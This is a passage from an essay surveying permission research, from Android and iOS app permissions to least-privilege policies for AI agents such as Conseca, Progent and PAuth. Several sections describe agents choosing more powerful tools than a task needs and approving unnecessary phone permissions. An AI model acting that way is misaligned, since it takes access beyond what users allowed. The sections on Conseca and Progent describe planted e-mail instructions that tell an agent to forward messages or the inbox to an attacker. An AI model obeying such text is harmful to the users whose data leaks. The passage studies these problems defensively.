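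Those accesses are also the ones users understand least. *Enhancing Mobile Application Permissions with Runtime Feedback and Constraints*, by Jung, Han and Wetherall, reports a field study in which most participants expected apps to collect data for advertising and analytics but were still often surprised by how much apps collected in the background and shared with other companies. The coffee app has the same difficulty for a harmless reason, because it responds to rising humidity without the user tapping anything.

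*AWare* warns that a malicious app may trick users into allowing hidden operations even if the system connects operations with user input, such as a tap. It therefore binds each request for a sensor to the input that led to it and to the way the app obtained that input. The user authorises this combination once, and the system can reuse the authorisation when the combination recurs. If the app later uses the same button to request the microphone instead of the camera, the earlier approval doesn't apply.

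### Predicting the user's answer

For background accesses, a system can try to predict what the user would decide. In *RiskMon*, Jing, Ahn and colleagues (2014) used people's existing apps as a guide. They objected that store information such as descriptions doesn't show how and when an app uses a sensitive resource.

RiskMon first asks users to choose the installed apps they trust and to rank groups of permissions by relevance to each one. It then learns a baseline from how the trusted apps call protected functions, and scores the risk of each later access by any app by how far it departs from that baseline. Someone who trusts Netflix, for example, implicitly accepts similar risks from Pandora, an Internet radio app, because both stream media from a server.

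RiskMon currently ranks apps by their total risk and leaves the decision to the user. But it intercepts each call before the app receives the result, so Jing and colleagues foresee using it to grant permissions automatically. Its main assumption, that users accept what their trusted apps do, would then become a serious weakness. People may trust an app because it works well, without knowing what it does in the background. If a trusted app tracks their location all day, RiskMon learns that such tracking is acceptable.

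For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that recorded when apps used protected resources and under what circumstances. They collected 27 million data points and interviewed the participants about particular accesses. At least 80% of the participants would have liked to block at least one access, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the accesses. One important factor in their preferences was whether the app was visible at the time.

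In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues used such information to make the decisions. In a field study, phones sometimes prompted the 131 participants to say whether they would allow an access that was taking place. A classifier trained on their answers, behaviour and context was meant to allow appropriate accesses, deny inappropriate ones and prompt the user only when its prediction was uncertain. It predicted participants' decisions correctly 96.8% of the time, making about a quarter as many errors as the systems then in use.

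An error rate of 3.2% still matters when apps access data so often. At that rate, a classifier that handled 1,000 accesses in a day would get about 32 wrong. The figure also combines wrongly refused accesses, which may break a function, with wrongly allowed ones. And the classifier predicts whether the user would consent to an access, not whether the app needs it. A user may be happy to allow an access that the app doesn't need, or may refuse one without realising that a function depends on it.

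Descriptions have little influence on this method, so it is harder for a developer to gain access by wording them carefully. But the classifier needs answers from users, and those answers may depend on what the developer tells them.

### The reasons developers give

Apple's iOS 6 let developers add a short explanation to the system's permission dialog, so users could see the developer's reason when deciding. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues studied these explanations in *The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphone User Behavior* (2014). In an online survey of 772 smartphone users, people were significantly more likely to approve requests with explanations. The researchers also analysed 4,400 iOS apps and found explanations for only about 19% of permission requests.

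An explanation can increase consent without telling the user much. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Android Runtime-Permission Rationales* (2018), Liu, Leng and colleagues examined the explanations that Android apps show in addition to the system's dialog. Fewer than a quarter of the apps provided any, and explanations were even rarer for purposes that users find hard to understand. Many explanations added nothing to Android's standard message, and a significant proportion stated an incorrect purpose. Apps that explained a permission at run time were also more likely to explain it in their store descriptions. Asking developers to explain permissions in a second place may therefore mainly produce more text from those who already explain them.

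Together, the two results are a problem for any system that enforces users' answers. If explanations make people more willing to agree, and some explanations are wrong, a system that learns from the answers will also learn from mistaken approvals. It might then allow later accesses without giving the user another chance to question the explanation.

Apple now requires apps to include an explanation, called a purpose string, for using resources such as the camera, microphone, contacts and location. If an app tries to use one of these without the string, iOS terminates it. Apple's review guidelines also require the string to describe the use clearly and completely. iOS can check that the string exists, but Apple's reviewers must judge whether it is true.

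Android does not require apps to explain their permission requests, but Google recommends an explanation when the user may not understand the request. Its store policy requires a prominent disclosure if an app collects personal data in a way users would not reasonably expect. The Play store will also require developers to declare why an app needs access to the full contact list. A reviewer will be able to compare the stated reason with the app and refuse to publish the app, whereas a user looking at a dialog can only decide whether to believe the reason.

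## What carries over to the privileges of AI agents

A scheduling agent may use a calendar tool from a developer its user has never heard of. Like an app, the tool comes with a description, which a checker can compare with the tool's code. Most of what the Android researchers learned applies here with few changes.

Unlike an app description, a user's request to an agent comes from the person whose data is at stake, covers a single task and rarely mentions tools. Systems that derive an agent's privileges from the request must also infer unstated needs, but users leave them out for different reasons than app developers do.

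### Tool descriptions and their code

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Each tool has a name, a list of inputs and usually a description in ordinary language. The agent's language model chooses tools by reading this text and can't see their code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions with the code for tools from 2,214 Python servers.

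The DCIChecker system gathers a tool's main function, the helper functions it calls and any sensitive operations, such as web requests. It then prompts a language model to judge whether this code is consistent with the tool's description and, separately, whether it is inconsistent. A third prompt settles any disagreement. The wording of the question made a large difference. On 400 tools that the researchers had labelled, the model found only 47% of the inconsistent descriptions with the first prompt alone. With the second, it found all of them, but about one in five of the descriptions it flagged were actually consistent.

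DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description. Among the other 17,030, it found 1,907 whose description didn't match the code. Shi and colleagues report this as 11.2% of the tools with descriptions and 9.9% of all tools. About a third of the servers had at least one tool with such a mismatch.

The true share of inconsistent tools is probably a little higher. The researchers report a recall of 97.5%, but they measured it on 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 it had passed, although overall it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools were inconsistent. At that rate, DCIChecker missed roughly 380 inconsistent tools among the 15,123 it passed, which would put its recall at about 83% and the share of inconsistent tools at about 13%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors.

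Most of the mismatches didn't involve hidden access. The most common kind (35%) was a description that overstated what the code could do. That may lead an agent to choose the wrong tool, but it doesn't expose data. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, made up 25% of the cases, or nearly 3% of the tools with descriptions. The paper's example is a weather tool that also saves the city in the user's history and reports the query to an analytics service. An advertising library in an Android app causes the same mismatch, and the developer may likewise think it harmless.

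The 11% can't be compared with the nine in ten apps that had a questionable permission, because AutoCog counted permissions that the description didn't explain, while DCIChecker flags a tool only if its code and description are inconsistent. A tool also usually does one thing, whereas an app does many, so a tool's description has less to leave out.

### Skills have no real manifest

A skill is a folder that contains instructions for an agent in a file called SKILL.md, often along with scripts. An agent that loads the skill follows the instructions and may run the scripts. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the specification requires only a name and a description. The optional `allowed-tools` field lists tools, but the specification doesn't define how to enforce it. No field states which files the skill reads or which servers it contacts.

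A skill's `allowed-tools` field looks like an Android manifest but works differently. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) says the field lists tools the skill may use without asking, and that in at least one major agent every other tool remains available. Android blocks whatever the manifest leaves out, so developers have a reason to declare too many permissions. In an agent that keeps unlisted tools available, leaving out a tool leads at worst to an extra confirmation prompt.

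A missing declaration therefore reveals very little. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library in which 100 of 163 skills use the field, and warns that the other 63 may still need tools. The existing declarations are also broad. 94 of the 100 skills ask for a shell, which can replace many narrower tools because it lets an agent run commands.

Without a reliable list of permissions like the one AutoCog started from, a checker has to work out what a skill does from the skill itself. *SkillConsist* (2026) extracts a skill's declared and implemented behaviour, puts both into the same format, and looks for conflicts or for anything that appears in only one of them. Declared and implemented behaviour are harder to separate in a skill than in an app because SKILL.md can contain both. The same sentence may inform the reader and instruct the agent.

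Skills also have the weakness that iRecorder exploited. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that one approval at installation lasts across sessions, and that the user doesn't have to renew it when the skill's content changes.

Some checks for tools go further than the Android systems did. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) presents a method that infers which files an MCP tool needs from its description, launch settings, source code and any inputs that contain file paths. For a tool that stages changes in a code repository, the method infers write access to the repository and read access to the software the tool depends on. It then makes a harmless call to test whether these rights are enough. This test catches some missing rights before a user encounters them, but it doesn't cover everything the tool may have to do.

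### Conseca: a policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a Google research prototype that writes a new security policy for every request. They regard mobile permissions as the best existing example of a platform that captures users' preferences in many contexts, but doubt that users could manage permissions for every task an agent might do. Conseca works as follows:

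1. A separate language model receives the request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer trusts, such as e-mail addresses and folder names. It doesn't see the contents of e-mails, because an attacker could have written them.
2. For each function of each tool, the model writes whether the agent may call it, what the arguments must look like and why.
3. An ordinary program compares every action the agent proposes with these rules. If it refuses an action, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

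In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work e-mails and answer any urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting e-mails. It allows sending them if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work.com address and the subject contains "urgent".

These rules are sensible, but they are too loose in one place and too strict in another. The recipient pattern looks for "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so it would also accept bob@work.com.example.org. The subject pattern is case-sensitive, so Alice's agent couldn't reply under the subject "URGENT: server down" or "Server down". *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that its own rules can be wrong even though they are deterministic.

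Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and e-mail tasks, with five trials of each:

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, everything except deletion allowed | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, no changes allowed | 0.0 |

They also planted an e-mail that asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to act on urgent e-mails. Neither the fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion nor the agent without a policy blocked it. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one attack, on tasks they wrote themselves.

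The two tasks lost on average show that the permissions needed for a task depend partly on the agent, so a policy that is correct for the task can still be too strict for the agent carrying it out. Conseca blocked some actions that a task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it. A more flexible agent could have written the file directly, but this one got stuck.

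### Progent: rights that change during the task

Conseca's policy model has no access to the contents of e-mails, so it can't predict what a request like "do what my manager's e-mail asks" will require. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the policy as the agent gets more information.

In their main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The tasks listed in it are to summarize recent e-mails and post on the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model therefore proposes a new policy that also allows the agent to read e-mails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once the agent has found the name, the model limits posting to that recipient.

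One of the recent e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. This creates an apparent need, just as Alice's list created a real one. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that decides logical questions, to check whether a new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If the new policy allows no additional calls, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval, either from a person or through settings chosen in advance.

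On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, Progent reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 39.9% to 1.0% and maintained the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. The first policy, based on the user's request, reduced the rate to 2.5% on its own, so the request contained most of the information needed to stop these attacks. Only 6% of later changes to the policy added permissions.

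Two features of the test make it hard to judge how well Progent infers needs. The researchers allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, so the language model never had to infer the need for them. In the main test, they also approved every new right automatically, as a careless user might. The 1.0% therefore reflects the model's judgement about what to propose, without the protection that a user's refusals would add. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added right, no attack succeeded.

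On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Both parallels apply here, because a policy inferred from the user's request still relies on what developers say about their tools.

Shi and colleagues also used AgentDojo to compare Progent with a simpler defence, in which a language model chooses the necessary tools before the task and removes the rest. This defence is closest to what WHYPER and AutoCog did, since it grants or refuses each tool as a whole. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and broke more tasks, which they attribute to its ignoring the tools' arguments. For example, an agent that has to send one message to Alice can then send any message to anyone.

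### Later systems and the authority of a request

Several other systems derive rights from a request. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes DRIFT, which predicts a sequence of function calls and the limits on their arguments, and can revise both while the agent works. MiniScope chooses permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. Task Shield checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. The survey calls this check a test of relevance, not an independent grant of authority.

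*Beyond OAuth* (2026) goes further and treats the request itself as the authorisation. Its system, PAuth, grants the operations that the task implies, including their arguments. The user doesn't have to approve these operations separately, and no rights remain afterwards.

An app description can't authorize access, because a developer can't consent on the user's behalf. Users can consent through their requests to an agent, so when a request implies that the agent needs access, that is also a reason to grant it. Whether to grant access remains a separate question whenever the request affects someone else. For example, if an employee asks an agent to send a customer list to a friend, the request clearly implies permission to send it, but the employee may not be entitled to give that permission.

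The text may also include words the user didn't write. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt could lead PAuth to grant more than the user intended. If a user pastes a stranger's e-mail into a request, for example, the stranger's words become part of the text that determines what is authorised.

### One lunch request, five methods

Suppose a user asks an agent to "find a time for lunch with Priya next week and invite her". In a typical office, the agent needs five rights: to read the user's calendar, find Priya's address, see when she is free, create an event and send her the invitation. The table gives hand estimates, not test results, of the rights each method from the mobile research would infer from this request. The second and third methods would need a large record of earlier requests and the tools that agents used for them.

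| Needed right | Word matching | Store statistics | Peer comparison | Action-level context | Purpose tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's calendar | Perhaps | Yes | Normal | Yes | Yes, for scheduling |
| Find Priya's address | No | Yes | Normal | Yes | Yes, for scheduling |
| See when Priya is free | No | Perhaps | Depends on the group | Yes | Only if her data allows it |
| Create an event | No | Yes | Normal | Yes | Not covered |
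| Send the invitation | No | Yes | Normal | Yes | Not covered |

Word matching does worst because the request doesn't name a calendar, an address book or an e-mail account. A system like WHYPER might connect "time" with a calendar field such as the date, but "Priya" and "her" don't resemble any field of a contact record. Such a system would deny at least four of the five rights.

AutoCog-style statistics would probably find most of the needed rights, since requests that contain "lunch" and "invite" usually involve a calendar and a message. They would also add any other right that agents habitually use for such requests. If earlier agents searched the whole mailbox for an address when the contact list would have been enough, this agent would get access to the mailbox too. The method would also grant access to all contacts rather than just Priya's record.

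Peer comparison groups the request with other scheduling tasks and flags unusual actions, rather than deriving rights from the request itself. It would rightly flag deleting files. It would also flag searching old e-mails for Priya's address when she isn't in the address book, although that may be the only way to find it.

Judging each action in its context comes closest to what the agent needs. Before the agent sends an invitation, the check can verify that the recipient is Priya and that the agent has found a free time. FlowCog took its context from the words on an app's screen, whereas an agent's context includes the results of earlier tool calls. A calendar entry from a stranger could contain an instruction to invite him as well, and a checker that read it might accept it as a reason to allow the invitation. Conseca therefore keeps such text away from the model that writes the policy.

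A purpose tree addresses whether data is available for a given purpose at all, which the other methods ignore. Under Byun and Li's compliance rule, the user's calendar could be open to Scheduling but closed to Advertising. Priya's calendar has its own allowances and prohibitions, set by her or her employer, and the user's request can't change them. But someone still has to classify the request as Scheduling, and the tree doesn't list the steps that scheduling takes.

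Conseca could infer all five rights at once because its language model captures how people usually arrange lunch. If the developer had included the address book in the trusted context, the policy could also limit the invitation to Priya's address. Progent could start with a search for her address and then restrict the invitation to the address found.

If the address book contains two Priyas, neither system can determine from the request which one the user means. *Sapien* (2026) reports that its system, another of this kind, permits every action that fits an ambiguous request. If the user asks the agent to reply to Bob and the inbox contains e-mails from two Bobs, the system lets the agent reply to either.

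### How the settings differ

The differences between the three kinds of text explain why some methods carry over better than others.

| | App description | Tool or skill description | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's motive | To attract users | To get agents and users to choose the tool | To get a task done |
| Reach | All users of the app | All agents that load it | One task |
| Rights | In the manifest | Often undeclared | Partly unknown at the start |
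| Data for training | Tens of thousands of apps with declared permissions | Many skills, often without declarations | Small sets, often synthetic |
| Test of correctness | Readers' labels or the app's code | The code | Whether the task succeeds without unneeded rights |

A developer may hide how an app uses data or invent a reason for it. Users normally have no motive to mislead their own agents about what a task needs, so detecting lies matters less. But developers know what their app does, while a user may not know which tools the agent will call and so can't accurately describe what it needs.

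An app store can check a description once for everyone who installs the app, so a few minutes of a reviewer's time is worthwhile when thousands of people use it. Nobody will spend that long deciding which permissions an AI agent needs to send a lunch invitation. However, a mistake about those permissions affects only that task, and the user may be available to correct it.

#### Needs that appear on the way

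An app's developer can list its permissions before publication because the code already contains every call the app can make. An agent instead chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. If its calendar tool is broken, for example, the agent may need another way to find a free time. *Sapien* cites such obstacles as a reason policies written in advance can make a task fail.

An agent can also stop needing a right before its task ends. Once the agent has chosen a time for lunch, it no longer needs to read the calendar. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes granting coding agents rights for one part of a task and withdrawing them when that part is finished. Android's "Only this time" option is similar, but an agent may go through several such stages within a minute.

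Some rules make sense only when applied while the agent is working. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a rule that agents must not both read an uploaded file and contact a website, since they could leak the file. The rule blocked 28 of the 90 legitimate tasks of a company's data department when it was applied before the task to all the department's rights. All 28 needed web access, but none needed to read an uploaded file. The rule removed web access because the department held both rights. A check at the moment of use would have let these tasks through.

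#### Too little data, and no single right answer

No public dataset comparable to AutoCog's app store data links real requests to the rights they needed. *Context Matters* (2026) assembled 238,180 different skills, but a skill is not a request. Tsai and Bagdasarian say that a thorough evaluation of Conseca would need data from real agent applications.

Using logs of what agents do as a substitute would repeat AutoCog's confusion of common practice with need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between a tool with more rights than necessary and one with fewer. Six of the 11 language models tested chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes the same kind of test and reports that agents make this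 choice more often after a tool fails temporarily. A system trained on logs of these choices would learn to grant agents more rights than they need.

Even a careful expert may not be able to say which rights are the minimum. In the lunch example, the agent could find out when Priya is free by reading her calendar, or by sending her an extra message and reading her reply. Neither set of rights contains the other, so calling one smaller requires a judgement about which kind of access is worse.

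*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and reports that MiniScope settles such cases by assigning weights to permissions, without discussing whether there is only one best answer. It also reports that one benchmark excluded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous. Excluding them makes scores easier to calculate but removes the cases in which an agent's designers most need guidance.

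### Misses add up over a task

In AutoCog's evaluation, recall was 92%. If a system inferred each of the five rights for the lunch request independently with the same recall, it would find all five in 66% of tasks (0.92⁵). With ten rights, the figure would be 43%. To find all five in 95% of tasks, it would need a recall of about 99% for each.

This calculation is an illustration, not a measured rate for any agent. The misses may not be independent, because a vague request can hide several needs. They would then cluster in fewer tasks, and more than 66% of tasks would get every permission they need. But the calculation shows why recall that seems good for single permissions can be poor for whole tasks. An app without one permission usually loses one function, whereas an agent without permission to send the invitation fails at the whole task, possibly after it has already put the lunch in the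 user's calendar.

Noyan measured this kind of failure directly. The test used 600 requests for an imaginary company with six departments and 15 permissions. A language model wrote the requests and labelled the permissions each one needed, and an independent expert agreed with almost all of the labels. Noyan compared three systems on 100 of the requests:

| System | Tasks missing a needed permission | Tasks given an unneeded permission |
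|---|---|---|
| Word statistics, trained on 500 requests | 43% | 33% |
| RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on 500 requests | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples | 11% | 42% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission and have a precision of at least 90%. No version of either language model met both conditions. With its recommended settings, RoBERTa granted about 2.4 permissions per task on average, so most of these tasks were simpler than arranging lunch. At two or three permissions per task, even a recall of about 90% for each permission would leave roughly a fifth of tasks without a permission they needed.

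These rates come from invented requests, and the test set has only 100 tasks, so each task changes the result by a percentage point. RoBERTa was trained and tested on the same six departments, so it may also have learned patterns specific to them. The results could well be worse on real requests, which are often shorter and less clear.

The experiment still shows the value of deriving permissions from each request. Limiting an agent to the permissions its department might need cut its risk-weighted access by only 28% compared with granting all 15. Adding RoBERTa's predictions increased the reduction to 84%. Both figures count every refusal as a reduction in risk, including mistaken ones.

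### What language models change

Language models remove some of the old limits. A language model can infer that an invitation needs an address without WHYPER's vocabulary or AutoCog's thousands of apps. In Noyan's test, Claude Haiku granted too few permissions for about a quarter as many tasks as the word statistics did, although it was given six examples instead of 500. This suggests that general knowledge can make up for much of the missing training data. Conseca's tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro and Progent's main tests used GPT-4o, so newer models will probably do better.

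Making the system more generous did little to fix the remaining misses, which suggests that most of them weren't due to caution. When Noyan lowered the confidence Claude Haiku required to grant a permission, the share of tasks missing a permission they needed fell only from 11% to 10%, while risk-weighted excess access rose to more than two and a half times its previous level. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study with a similar result, in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and also granted sensitive or unused ones. That study concluded that the problem isn't simply a choice between strictness and generosity.

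Instructions meant to stop an agent from granting unnecessary permissions can also stop it from granting legitimate ones. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines agents that operate a phone's screen and answer permission dialogs themselves. A short reminder to check whether the task needs the permission reduced unnecessary approvals, but with two of the four models it also reduced legitimate ones. A more detailed prompt eliminated nearly all the unnecessary approvals but substantially reduced the legitimate ones.

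A language model may also understand a rule but write it down incorrectly. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model had one attempt to translate written rules into a policy language. It mistranslated 62.5% of the rules that denied access and left the necessary condition out of 60% of the rules that depended on ownership. This attempt was the baseline for a better method, so it doesn't show the best a model can do. But someone had already stated what was needed and what was prohibited, which should be the easy case.

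The more lasting difficulty is information that isn't in the request. A better model can infer that arranging lunch involves a calendar, but it can't infer from the request what an unopened e-mail says or which of two Priyas the user wants to see. It can guess from what people usually want, but some guesses will be wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, so it got about one in seven wrong.

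That paper argues that language models should help users express what they want, not decide it for them. A model could draft the policy, point out what is unclear and ask about it before starting work, since the person who wrote the request is usually still there to answer. An app store can't do this with a description, because the developer wrote it long before and the user may never meet the developer.

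An agent that asked about everything would be useless, and most users would probably ignore its questions, as they did Android's permission lists. But an agent can ask more specific questions, such as "Should I send the invitation to Priya Shah or Priya Nair?" That is easier to answer than whether an app may read all contacts, and the answer both tells the agent whom to invite and gives it permission to send the invitation.
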